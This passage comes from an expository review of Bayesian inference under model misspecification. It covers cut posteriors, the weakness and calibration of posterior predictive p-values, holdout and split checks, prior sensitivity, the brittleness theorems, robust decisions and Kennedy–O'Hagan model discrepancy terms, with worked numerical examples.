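Pompe and colleagues propose the bootstrap as a repair. It adapts the loss-likelihood bootstrap to two steps. The first step finds the best θ for the reweighted first measurements, and the second holds θ at that value and finds the best φ for the reweighted second measurements. Each person has the same random weight in both steps, so the results reflect the correlation. In large samples this gives the sandwich variance for the two-step estimate. But the least-wrong φ here is 1.5, while the true slope is 1, so even intervals with correct coverage are covering the distorted slope rather than the true one.

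Frazier and Nott (2022), in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, derive a separate normal approximation for φ at each value of θ, so an analyst can draw φ from it instead of running a new chain for every θ. They also let each module have its own loss and learning rate, so an analyst can replace the likelihood with a robust loss in the suspect module and keep it in the trusted one.

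### Newer methods and applications

Computing a cut posterior requires p(θ | y₁) but not the first dataset itself, so a second team can build on published results without the original records. *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* (2025) develops neural-network approximations for this situation. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) extends partial cuts to copula models, which describe each variable separately and then the dependence between them. In these models, a wrong description of one variable can distort the estimated dependence.

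*Bayesian palaeoclimate reconstruction from zero-inflated count-compositional pollen data* (2026) uses a cut to reconstruct past climate from pollen at an Italian lake. The fossil pollen counts inform the climate estimates but don't alter the fitted relationship between climate and pollen. *Nested MCMC for Uncertainty Propagation in Spatial Modeling of Temporal Long-Memory* (2026), a brain-imaging paper, uses a cut to carry uncertainty about each person's brain signals into a model of the population, although no one suspects that model of being wrong.

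### The case against cutting

The oldest complaint about cut posteriors is that they don't condition on all the data. Plummer agrees that a cut posterior is a valid probability distribution but not a true posterior. Frazier and Nott cite a 2022 proof by Geoff Nicholls and colleagues that cut updating still meets the coherence requirement for data processed in stages. The complaint matters little to an analyst who doesn't believe the joint model, because the arguments for conditioning on all the data apply only if the analyst believes it.

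The loss of information is a more serious drawback. In the measurement example, the second set is worth about 91 extra sound measurements under the model, and a cut discards all of that information. The cut posterior's center has a smaller average squared error than the full posterior's only if the true bias is above about 0.18, which is almost twice the model's standard deviation for the bias.

Cutting can bias an estimate even when both modules are correct. Suppose infection rates vary between countries with variance 1, surveys measure them with error variance 1/4, and cancer depends linearly on infection. The analyst knows both variances. Rates drawn from the survey posteriors contain errors unrelated to cancer, which flatten the fitted line to 80% of its true slope on average. The full posterior avoids this by also using the cancer data to estimate each country's infection rate. The lower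 slope under the cut in the HPV example may therefore be partly due to the cut itself. Uncertainty about the infection rates accounted for 98% of the uncertainty about that slope, so the flattening might be large. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026), which also fits its modules separately, gives conditions under which the result approximates a coherent joint posterior.

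An analyst also has to know which module to trust. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) assumes that only the second module is misspecified, as most of this literature does. If the analyst in the measurement example trusted the wrong dataset and cut the feedback from the 100 sound measurements, the posterior for θ would be centered on 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and its error would be twice that of the full posterior. A model with more than two modules can be cut in more places. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (2022) defines the options, but the analyst still has to choose among them. The review *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) lists this choice among the method's main challenges, along with defining the modules and computing the result.

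A cut protects the trusted module only from faults in other modules. If the 100 sound measurements had a variance of 4 instead of 1, the cut posterior for θ would be too narrow, as in the earlier variance-4 example. Learning rates or the bootstrap can correct that width, but a cut can't correct a trusted module that measures the wrong quantity.

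## Posterior predictive checks and their weak p-values

Cutting feedback, changing the loss and lowering the learning rate all help an analyst who already suspects a fault in the model. Analysts usually look for faults with a posterior predictive check, in which they simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data.

### Comparing real data with simulated data

Guttman proposed the idea in 1967, and Rubin developed it in 1984. The analyst chooses a statistic T, which is any number computed from a dataset, such as its largest value. The check then has four steps:

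1. Draw a parameter value from the posterior.
2. Use it to simulate a replicate, a dataset of the same size as the real one.
3. Compute T for the replicate.
4. Repeat many times, and count the share of replicates in which T is at least as large as in the real data.

That share is the posterior predictive p-value. If it is close to 0 or 1, the fitted model rarely produces data like the real data in the respect T measures. In 1996, Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern extended the method in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness* to statistics that also depend on the parameters. They wanted to check models for which a sensible classical test is hard or impossible to construct, such as a model that reconstructs a brain image from gamma-ray counts.

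The check works well on the run of 515 heads in 1,000 tosses, where the two-coin posterior put 99.9995% probability on the 0.6 coin. Nearly all replicates come from that coin, which averages 600 heads with a standard deviation of about 15. Only about one in 190,000 replicates has 515 heads or fewer.

A posterior predictive p-value can be unremarkable even when a plot would show a misfit. If the two candidate coins have heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and exactly 500 of 1,000 tosses are heads, the posterior gives the coins even odds. Half the replicates then have about 400 heads and the other half about 600. The p-value for the number of heads is 0.5, although practically no replicate has close to 500.

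### Why some checks can never fail

In the variance-4 example, suppose there are 50 measurements and the model assumes a variance of 1, with a flat prior on the mean. If T is the sample mean, the check can't detect the wrong variance. The posterior is centered on the sample mean, so the replicates' means are distributed symmetrically around it and the p-value is 0.5 whatever the data are. If T is the sample variance, the check detects the problem easily, because about 95% of replicates have a sample variance between 0.64 and 1.43, while the real data's sample variance is usually near 4.

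The two checks differ because the analyst uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it. Fitting has already matched the sample mean but has no effect on the scatter. Most statistics fall somewhere in between. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, worked out what happens in large samples. For a true model with one parameter, the p-value behaves roughly like

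p ≈ Φ(Z · √[(1 − r²)/(1 + r²)])

where Z is a standard normal variable, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r is the correlation across datasets between T and the estimate of the parameter. If r is 0, the p-value is uniform, meaning that it falls below 0.05 in 5% of datasets, below 0.10 in 10%, and so on. If r is 1, it is stuck at 0.5.

For the sample median in the normal model, r² is about 0.64. If the model is true, the p-value falls below 0.05 in about one dataset in 4,000. If the true variance is 4, it falls below 0.05 in about 4% of datasets, so the check almost always misses an error that is obvious from the sample variance.

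Statisticians call such p-values conservative because they are rarely small when the model is true, and they may rarely be small even when it is false. A true model can also get small p-values too often, but Meng proved in 1994 that the p-value falls below α with probability at most 2α if the parameter comes from the prior and the data from the model. A threshold of 0.05 can therefore give false alarms up to 10% of the time, though the rate is usually below 5%.

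The bound has a short proof. Let U be the p-value that the analyst would compute if the parameter were known. U is uniform when the model is true, and the posterior predictive p-value is the average of U over the posterior. Averaging makes a quantity less variable, which can only lower the expected value of a convex function of it, so

E[max(0, 2a − p)] ≤ E[max(0, 2a − U)] = 2a²

Whenever p is at most a, the expression inside the left-hand average is at least a. So a × P(p ≤ a) can't exceed 2a², and dividing by a gives the bound P(p ≤ a) ≤ 2a.

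Weak checks are a practical problem in the study of evolutionary trees, where false certainty is common. King notes that biologists don't routinely run posterior predictive simulations, but that the simulations often reveal misspecification when they do. In *Testing adequacy for DNA substitution models*, Chen, Kenney and colleagues (2019) cite earlier work in which such simulations failed to reject models that were clearly too simple. Their test sorts the sites of a sequence into bins with similar mixes of the four nucleotides, then compares the observed and expected number of sites in each bin. On real data, it rejected even the most complex of the standard DNA models.

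### Making the p-value uniform

One remedy is to remove from the posterior whatever it learned from T. Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, proposed two ways of doing so. The partial posterior predictive p-value follows the same four steps but draws the parameters from

p(θ) · p(y | θ) / p(T(y) | θ), rescaled to sum to one

Dividing by the probability of T leaves only the information in the rest of the data. The conditional predictive p-value instead conditions on an estimate of θ computed from the distribution of the data given T. Robins and colleagues showed that both p-values are uniform in large samples when the model is true.

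In an example from the CBMS-MUM (2012) lecture slides, the model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown variance, and the test statistic T is the absolute value of the sample mean. Suppose four measurements average 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Because the measurements are far from zero, the ordinary posterior is concentrated on large variances. Under the usual vague prior the p-value is 0.12, and with four measurements it could never fall below 0.116, however far they were from zero. The partial posterior estimates the variance only from the scatter around the sample mean, and gives a p-value of 0.0004.

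Computing the partial posterior requires the probability of T at every parameter value. This probability rarely has a formula, and the analyst has to redo the calculation for each new statistic. The partial posterior also fails when T contains all the information in the data about the parameter. Removing T then leaves only the prior, and if the prior is flat, the analyst cannot simulate from it.

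Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, keep the ordinary p-value but work out how surprising it is. Their method is a double simulation:

1. Run the ordinary check on the real data, with A replicates.
2. Draw B parameter values from the prior and simulate a dataset from each.
3. Run the whole check again on every simulated dataset.
4. Report the share of simulated datasets whose p-value is at least as small as the real one.

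The resulting p-value is uniform by construction if the model and prior are right. Setting both A and B to 1,000 requires a million replicates and usually a thousand extra posterior computations.

Hjort and colleagues use Simon Newcomb's 1882 measurements of the speed of light as their motivating case. A well-known textbook reports a check for asymmetry in the middle of the data, which gave a p-value of 0.26 from 200 replicates, and concludes that chance could easily explain any asymmetry. Hjort and colleagues got 0.208 with a million replicates. They object that neither figure can be interpreted without knowing how often the check gives values that small. Depending on the model, a p-value of 0.28 can be extremely surprising and one of 0.06 unremarkable.

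Double simulation also tests the prior, whether or not the analyst wants it to. In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, Gelman (2013) considers a single measurement of 500 with variance 1, and a prior for its mean centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 100. The posterior is centered on 499.95 with a standard deviation of about 1, which is a good estimate, and the ordinary p-value is 0.486. But the calibrated p-value is 3 × 10⁻⁷, because 500 is five prior standard deviations from zero. Widening the prior's standard deviation to 5,000 barely changes the posterior but raises the calibrated p-value to 0.46.

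Calibration also doesn't help when the test statistic can't detect the model's error. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, fit a normal model with known variance to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the sample mean doesn't converge as the sample grows. With the sample mean as T, the ordinary p-value is close to 0.5 for both normal and Cauchy data. They show that two kinds of calibration, including double simulation, make the p-value uniform for both, so the check still can't distinguish them. Their argument assumes that random simulation error dominates the p-value. Without that error, double simulation would compare the sample mean with the prior, which still wouldn't test whether the data are normal.

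### Testing on data held back from the fit

*Rejoinder* (2000), Bayarri and Berger's reply to commentators, reports Michael Evans's view that the only way to avoid using the data twice is to split them. Moran and colleagues do this in their holdout check, which fits the model to one part of the data, simulates replicates of the other part, and compares T in the replicates with T in the held-out data. Li and Huggins (2022) independently proposed the same method in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* and called it the single split check. Both papers prove that the p-value is uniform in large samples if the model is true and T is approximately normal.

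In the Cauchy example, the holdout check rejects the normal model with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows, because the means of the two parts are far apart. In a simulated regression with 50 observations and 100 predictors, a very wide prior led to overfitting. The holdout check rejected the model, but the ordinary check and both calibrated versions did not. Moran and colleagues also simulated six measured features that depended on two hidden factors, partly through curved relationships, and fitted a two-factor linear model, which was too simple. The ordinary check rejected it in 12.6% of datasets and the holdout check in 63.2%, although the holdout p-values were not exactly uniform when the relationship really was linear.

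Moran and colleagues fitted a model that treats each article as a mixture of topics to 100,000 *New York Times* articles, varying the number of topics. The ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5 up to 1,000 topics, while the holdout check began to reject the model above 200. Neither check rejected the model when it had too few topics. They suggest that a model with too few topics makes such spread-out forecasts that real data don't stand out among them.

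A single split can still miss a fault even with unlimited data. In the variance-4 example with the sample mean as T, the held-out and fitted means typically differ by twice as much as the model predicts. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore rejects the model in 33% of datasets at any sample size, for the same reason that the ordinary interval's coverage stays at 67%. If the true variance is 1/4 instead, the test almost never rejects the model.

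To fix this, Li and Huggins propose a divided check. The analyst divides the data into roughly √N parts, runs a single split check on each, and tests whether the resulting p-values look uniform. For 10,000 measurements in the variance-4 example, they recommend 91 parts. About 30 of the 91 p-values would be extreme enough to reject the model at the 5% level, compared with four or five if the model were true.

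Li and Huggins tested the methods on counts whose scatter didn't match the Poisson model they fitted, using the sample mean as T and up to 50,000 observations. The table shows how often each check rejects the false model at the 5% level. The figures for the single split come from their large-sample formula.

| True variance relative to the model's | Ordinary check | Single split | Divided check |
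|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | under 0.01% | near 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.6% | near 100% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 4% | less than 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 38% | near 100% |
| 21 | 0% | 67% | near 100% |
| 201 | 0% | 89% | near 100% |

When the test statistic T was the average squared count, all three checks detected the fault in large samples, so an ordinary check with a well-chosen statistic can do as well as the newer ones. In one test on grouped data, where individual observations had twice the assumed variance, the ordinary check performed best.

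When the Poisson model was true, the split checks kept false alarms near 5% if the analyst held out half the data. The divided check gave too many false alarms when the split was 10% to 90%, even with 5,000 observations. Li and Huggins advise against single splits when the prior carries 10% or more of the weight in the posterior, and against divided checks when it carries 1% or more. Splitting also leaves less data for both fitting and testing, the result depends on how the data are split, and some statistics make sense only for the whole dataset. The extra computing time is modest, since a single split requires one more fit, to part of the data, and a divided check takes about as long as fitting the model once.

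Splitting the data also lets the check imitate the way the model will be used. Li and Huggins fitted a regression to delays of flights from New York in 2013 and checked it with a statistic based on the average delay. The ordinary p-value was 0.13. It was 0.63 when they held out short stretches throughout the year, so the model could fill gaps in the record, but it was below 0.001 when they held out the later half of the data, so the model couldn't forecast.

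*Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) presents a method that gives uniform p-values at any sample size without splitting the data. The analyst rewrites every random element of the model as a function of independent random numbers between 0 and 1, then draws those numbers from the posterior. If the model and prior are right, the drawn numbers look like independent uniform draws. In the variance-4 example, about a third of the numbers for the measurements would fall in the outermost 5% of the range. The analyst can also use the numbers to find which part of a model is wrong, and any model has natural default tests. Like double simulation, the method tests the prior together with the rest of the model.

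### Does the p-value need to be uniform?

Gelman argues that the weakness of these p-values usually doesn't matter. He assumes that all his models are false and that enough data would reject any of them, so he has no interest in maximizing the chance of rejection. A model that puts the probability of heads at 0.50 when it is really 0.51 would survive most tests on 100 tosses and fail by about 20 standard deviations on a million, though it would be equally wrong in both cases. He uses checks to find out where a model's predictions differ from the data. When the model fits the sample mean, a p-value of 0.5 correctly indicates the fit. He also reads a p-value of 0.4 as a forecast that, if the model is right, the test statistic T has a 40% chance of being larger in the next dataset than in this one. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, traces the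 whole dispute to whether the goal is to reject at a specified rate or to explore misfit.

Gelman's 2013 paper also gives a case where the ordinary check fails by his own standard. An analyst plans 1,000 measurements but observes only ten, fills in the other 990 from the fitted model, and tests whether the full set is skewed. Because 99% of the full set is simulated, it looks like the replicates even if the ten actual measurements are badly skewed. A calibrated p-value would work here. He advises caution with statistics that depend heavily on parameters or on unobserved data.

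*Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) objects that the weakness of these p-values matters even when the only goal is to improve the model, because an insensitive check gives little guidance about what to change. It recommends breaking the usual checks down into more detailed ones.

For false certainty, Gelman's reply holds only if the analyst checks a statistic that targets the assumptions that determine the posterior's width. In the variance-4 example, the model fits the sample mean, but its interval for that mean is much too narrow, and checking the mean does not reveal this. For independent measurements, the statistic to check is the scatter. For the earlier series of readings with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbors, it is the correlation between neighbors, which would be near zero in every replicate. Statistics like these have little or no connection to the estimated mean, so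 their ordinary p-values are already nearly uniform, and the dispute over calibration hardly affects them.

### Letting language models choose the statistics

Choosing a good statistic takes knowledge of both the model and the subject, so researchers have begun to automate it. In 2024, Michael Li and colleagues introduced CriticAL, which uses a language model to propose statistics that might reveal discrepancies between a model and the data. It then uses ordinary hypothesis tests to identify which discrepancies are significant, which guards against invented ones. When the researchers planted known discrepancies in simulated data, CriticAL found them reliably without reporting false ones. Its criticisms also helped another language model improve on models that people had designed for real datasets.

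A program that can easily propose test statistics will try many of them. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a true model fails at least one 64% of the time. The usual remedies are to set a stricter threshold for each test, or to have the program choose statistics on one part of the data and test them on another. Conservative p-values can instead hide misfit. If a statistic is closely tied to the fitted parameters, its ordinary posterior predictive p-value stays near 0.5, and the program may wrongly conclude that this aspect of the model is sound. A statistician might notice that the check could never have failed, but the program needs a holdout check or another calibrated method to avoid the mistake.

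### Faults that no check will find

A model can pass a check and still be false. For example, a check on 54 heads in 100 tosses would not reveal that both candidates in the two-coin model are false.

A check also can't detect faults that its statistic ignores. In the earlier forecasting example, the posterior settled on a candidate that was right about rain but put the daily chance of an earthquake at one in a million instead of one in 1,000. This candidate would pass a check on the number of wet days but fail one on the number of earthquakes, because the record contains ten and the expected number under the model is 0.01. But a record of only 500 days would have a 61% chance of containing no earthquakes, and in that case no statistic could reveal the error.

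The same is true wherever there are no data. In the earlier experimental design example, the analyst fitted a straight line to measurements at the two ends of the range. A line can match the averages at any two points, so if the assumptions about the noise are right, the model describes these measurements perfectly. It will pass every ordinary, calibrated or holdout check, as well as the comparison with a predictively oriented posterior. Yet the line is badly wrong at the center, and the analyst can discover this only by measuring there.

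## Sensitivity to the prior, and priors on the model's own error

A sensitivity analysis varies one of a model's assumptions and measures how much the conclusions change. Analysts mostly vary the prior, but this rarely exposes a wrong likelihood, because with enough data very different priors lead to the same wrong answer. Varying the likelihood can reveal more, but it is harder to decide which alternatives are reasonable.

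### Ways to vary the prior

The simplest method is to refit the model with a few other priors. A more systematic one computes the range of posteriors over a whole class of priors. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, describe the contamination class that James Berger and Mark Berliner studied in 1986:

(1 − ε) × original prior + ε × any prior from a chosen set

In the two-coin example with ε = 0.2, the prior probability of the 0.6 coin can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. After 54 heads in 100 tosses, its posterior probability lies between 94% and 97%.

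Local methods measure how fast the posterior changes when the prior changes very slightly. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, automate this by raising the prior, and separately the likelihood, to a power α close to 1. For the likelihood, α is the learning rate of a tempered posterior. The method has four steps:

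1. Fit the model as usual and keep the posterior draws.
2. Weight each draw by p(θ)^(α−1). The weighted draws then follow the posterior that the prior p(θ)^α would give, so there is no need to refit the model.
3. Do the same for the likelihood, with weights p(y | θ)^(α−1).
4. For each parameter, measure the distance between the weighted and unweighted distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, and divide it by the change in log₂ α.

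Kallioinen and colleagues treat a result of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, that threshold corresponds to the mean shifting by about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.

| Sensitivity to the prior | Sensitivity to the likelihood | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Above 0.05 | The data dominate |
| Above 0.05 | Above 0.05 | The prior conflicts with the data |
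| Above 0.05 | Below 0.05 | The data carry little information about the parameter |

In one test, Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from 13 easier measurements and gave every coefficient the same normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates looked reasonable, but the coefficient for wrist circumference had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09. Wrists vary much less than waists, so their coefficient can be larger, and the prior was pulling it toward zero. Scaling the priors to the data moved the estimate from −1.45 to −1.86 and reduced the prior sensitivity to zero. They warn against adjusting priors repeatedly until the warnings disappear. The method also can't test a flat prior, because raising a flat prior to any power leaves it flat.

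### Why different priors agree on a wrong answer

The log posterior for independent data is

log p(θ | y) = log p(θ) + Σ log p(yᵢ | θ) − constant

The sum gains a term with every observation, but the prior contributes only once. Suppose two analysts use the same likelihood with different priors, p and q. Their posterior log odds between any two values θ and θ′ differ by

log [p(θ)/p(θ′)] − log [q(θ)/q(θ′)]

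This difference doesn't depend on the data, but the log odds grow roughly as n times the gap in KL divergence. The prior's share of them therefore shrinks roughly as 1/n, whether or not either candidate is true.

Suppose two analysts toss a fair coin but consider only two heads probabilities, 0.4 and 0.7. One starts out 99% sure of 0.4 and the other 99% sure of 0.7. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the first has odds of about 10³¹ to 1 for 0.4 and the second about 10²⁷ to 1, so both are almost certain of the same false value.

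Intervals can be too narrow even when the prior barely affects the posterior. Suppose two analysts fit a normal model that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. Their priors for the mean both have a standard deviation of 10, but one is centered on 0 and the other on 10. After 100 measurements, their posterior means differ by 0.001, and both 95% intervals cover the true mean only about 67% of the time.

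Agreement across priors is therefore not evidence that the likelihood is right. Power-scaling doesn't detect the error either. This model's likelihood, as a function of the mean, depends only on the sample average and the number of measurements, so the sensitivity values don't depend on how widely the measurements scatter. Under the table above, the result would count as a case where the data dominate, which is what default priors are meant to achieve.

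### Where the prior still matters

Prior sensitivity analysis is more useful when the data are limited. Kallioinen and colleagues modeled crime rates in 47 US states with 15 predictors, using two priors for the share of variation that the predictors explain. The posterior median of that share was 42% under one prior and 72% under the other. Their sensitivity analysis flagged the prior that gave 42%, and the model with that prior also predicted worse in cross-validation.

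Even a larger dataset can contain little information about a parameter. In a set of 200 Swiss banknotes, six measurements perfectly separate the genuine notes from the counterfeits. The likelihood of a logistic model then keeps rising as its coefficients grow, so the prior has to limit their size. Model probabilities also stay sensitive to the prior in large samples, as in the earlier example where widening a prior tenfold cut a model's probability about tenfold.

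Data on rare events combine small samples with little information. Suppose researchers believe that a condition affects about 1 person in 1,000, and they find no cases among 100 people in a new population. A beta prior with mean 1/1,000 and the weight of 1,000 earlier observations gives a posterior mean of 1 in 1,100. A uniform prior gives 1 in 102, nearly eleven times as high. The data can't show which is closer to the true rate, so a report that gave only one of these figures would hide how much the estimate depends on the prior.

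A wrong prior can produce false certainty even when the likelihood is correct. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) emphasizes that credible sets have the stated coverage on average only if the prior matches how the true parameters vary from case to case. Suppose the prior for a mean is normal with a standard deviation of 1, but the true means vary with a standard deviation of 3. With one measurement of variance 1 per case, 95% credible intervals contain the true mean only 62% of the time, compared with 94% with 100 measurements per case.

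Liu, Williams and Hannig doubt that sensitivity analysis solves this, because analysts usually try a few arbitrary priors, while a sufficiently extreme prior can overturn almost any conclusion. They instead adjust credible sets until the sets have at least the stated coverage at every parameter value. This guarantees coverage under any prior, but only if the likelihood is correct. In their simulations, ordinary credible sets were overconfident in some settings and the adjusted ones were not.

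### Small changes to the likelihood

Jewson says that formal sensitivity analyses of the likelihood are rare. One obstacle is that parameters often mean different things in different models, so comparing their posteriors makes little sense. Work he and colleagues published in 2024 compares the posterior predictive distributions instead.

Ordinary posteriors can be very sensitive to a model's tails. In the earlier instrument example, 900 readings lie around 0 and a fault puts 100 around 10. Under a normal model with variance 1, the estimated center is about 1. Replacing 1% of that model's probability with a normal distribution that has the same center and a standard deviation of 10 changes no event's probability by more than one percentage point. But it moves the estimated center to about 0.01, more than 30 posterior standard deviations away. With the density-power loss and β = 0.5, the estimated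 center is within about 0.001 of zero under both models.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, prove a much more general instability. Their theorem covers most standard models for continuous data. It concerns all the models and priors within a chosen distance of the original, and that distance can be as small as you like. If the measurements are precise enough, the posterior estimates from this set span at least the full range that the original model allowed before any data arrived. This holds for any dataset of any size. The distance can be total variation or the Prokhorov metric, which also treats small shifts in the data as small changes.

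The proof alters the model so that the observed data are improbable under most parameter values. In one example, the unknown is the mean of a distribution between 0 and 1, and the analyst observes one value near 0.5. The original model gives a posterior estimate of 0.5. The altered model divides the probability density in a tiny interval around the observed value by a billion, except under parameter values that put the mean close to 1. The interval is so narrow that the two models are almost indistinguishable, but the observation is now much more probable under those extreme parameter values than under the others, so the estimate moves close to 1.

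Owhadi and colleagues argue that the worst case in any Bayesian sensitivity analysis depends on the data. This is their reply to the objection that the set of alternatives is too permissive because nobody would propose a model with a hole exactly where the data turned out to be. Ruling out such models, they argue, leaves the same problem among those that remain. In their example, every candidate must give each observation a probability within 1% of a reference value. The highest possible estimate of a particular probability is still 0.5 before the data, 0.88 after 100 observations and practically 1 after 1,000. It rises because small errors in the likelihood multiply across observations in the same way as real evidence. If the candidates all gave the data exactly the same probability, the estimate would be stable, but nobody could learn anything from the data.

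The required precision limits what the theorems imply in practice. In a related result, the analyst specifies a prior only for the first k moments of a distribution between 0 and 1 (the averages of x, x² and so on). The highest possible estimate of the mean is 0.5 before the data, and after one measurement with accuracy δ it is at least

1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1))

This bound exceeds 0.5 only if δ is below about 0.00013 with one moment, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with three. For coarser measurements, the bound doesn't establish brittleness. Owhadi and colleagues also say that Bayesian methods are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), a companion paper, notes that the instability doesn't seem to come mainly from the Bayesian method.

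Sensitivity to a small change can be desirable when the original model is wrong. Owhadi and colleagues point out that giving the true distribution a tiny prior probability can be enough for the posterior to converge on it. After 515 heads in 1,000 tosses, the 0.6 coin has a posterior probability of 99.9995% in the two-coin model. If that model had also included a fair coin with a prior probability of one in a million, the fair coin's posterior probability would be about 77%.

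### Worst-case decisions

A wrong model may matter for one decision and not for another. Watson and Holmes therefore measure how much the expected loss of each option could rise if the posterior were somewhat wrong. They consider every distribution within a KL divergence C of the posterior, an approach that Hansen and Sargent developed in economics. The distribution in this set with the highest expected loss is

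worst case(θ) ∝ p(θ | y) exp(λL(θ))

where L(θ) is the loss if θ is true, and λ increases with C. This is the formula for a generalized posterior with the sign of the loss reversed. For small λ, the expected loss rises at a rate equal to the variance of the loss, so of two options with similar expected losses, the more variable one gets worse faster.

Suppose a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 55 cents. After 54 heads in 100 tosses, the two-coin forecast for heads is 0.59, so buying the ticket looks profitable. In the worst case, buying becomes unprofitable once the weight on the 0.6 coin falls below 75%, which requires a C of 0.29 nats. After 515 heads in 1,000 tosses, reaching that point requires 2.5 nats, so the purchase looks much safer. But if the coin is fair, the buyer still loses 5 cents per ticket on average.

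Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, made a general version of this objection. When a large dataset has concentrated the posterior, a fixed C lets it move very little, even if the model is badly wrong, so the impression of robustness is probably false. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) also notes that a set defined by this divergence contains no distribution that gives weight where the original gives none. If the candidates were 0.6 and 0.7, no value of C would allow a forecast of 0.5.

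The analyst can instead consider distributions close to the forecast for the next toss. The purchase then becomes unprofitable at a distance of only 0.004 nats after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 1,000, so more data no longer makes it look much safer. Either way, C is hard to choose. Robert and Rousseau consider KL neighborhoods too abstract for an analyst to choose it by intuition, and suggest setting limits on a quantity the analyst understands.

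### Sets of probabilities

Some statisticians prefer to report a range instead of choosing one distribution. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), Peter Walley developed a theory in which beliefs have lower and upper probabilities. One can get these by updating every distribution in a set and taking the lowest and highest results. Infra-Bayesian learning also uses sets of distributions. For decisions, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 judging each option by its expected loss under the least favorable prior in the set.

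Beta priors that carry the weight of two coin tosses can put the probability of heads on the next toss anywhere from 0 to 1 before any data. After 54 heads in 100 tosses, that probability ranges from 0.53 to 0.55. For the condition with no cases among 100 people, the same priors put the next person's probability of having it between 0 and 2%. If insurance against the condition cost 1% of the payout, that range alone would not be enough to decide whether to buy it.

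New information can even widen the range of probabilities, which statisticians call dilation. Suppose one coin is fair and a second, tossed independently, has an unknown probability q of heads. Someone tosses both and reveals only that they match. The probability that the fair coin landed heads was one half and is now q, which could be anything between 0 and 1. Owhadi and colleagues describe brittleness as an extreme form of dilation.

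A narrow range can also be wrong. If the prior probability of the 0.6 coin ranges from 1% to 99%, its posterior probability after 515 heads in 1,000 tosses is always at least 99.9%. A set of priors over the same two candidates doesn't represent doubt about whether either is true. To represent that doubt, the set must include other likelihoods, which usually widens the range of answers.

### A term for the model's own error

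Another way to represent that doubt is to include the model's error as an unknown in the analysis. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, did this for simulations of physical systems. If f(x, θ) is the simulator's output for input x, they write each observation as

zᵢ = f(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + noise

The model discrepancy δ is the difference between the real system and the simulator at the true parameter value, as a function of the inputs. Its prior is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the values of δ at any set of inputs as jointly normal, with similar values at nearby inputs.

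Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, tested the approach on an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator assumes no friction, so it calculates work as βx, where β is the machine's efficiency at very low effort. The true β is 0.65, but friction reduces the actual output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

Without a discrepancy term, more data makes the analyst surer of a wrong β. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives these estimates for three ranges of effort, with standard deviations in parentheses:

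| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 observations between 0.1 and 4, the true value is more than six standard deviations from the estimate. The least-wrong β also depends on the range, because friction matters more at high effort.

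Adding a Gaussian process with mean zero makes the posterior for β much wider and stops it from getting worse with more data, but in O'Hagan's results it still misses the true value of 0.65. The data can't separate β from the discrepancy, because for any β, the function δ(x) = (actual output) − βx fits perfectly. Even unlimited data would reveal only the sum βx + δ(x), so how that sum is split depends on the prior. A prior centered on zero favors small errors, while the real error is always negative and grows with effort.

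Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true value of β by giving δ a more realistic prior. They required that δ and its slope be zero at x = 0, and that the slope be negative at 0.5 and 1.5. The conditions at zero determine β, because the slope of the actual output there is β + δ′(0), which equals β when δ′(0) is zero. An engineer could justify these conditions by knowing that friction losses are almost zero at very low effort and grow as effort rises.

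*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends a discrepancy term because it helps keep simulator errors from biasing the parameters. The machine example shows that this can fail when the prior on the error is only a convenient default. According to *General Bayesian L^2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021), the value being estimated in Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach depends on the covariance chosen for the Gaussian process. An alternative is to estimate the value that minimizes the squared difference between simulator and reality. This value is well defined, but for the machine it is about 0.57, not 0.65.

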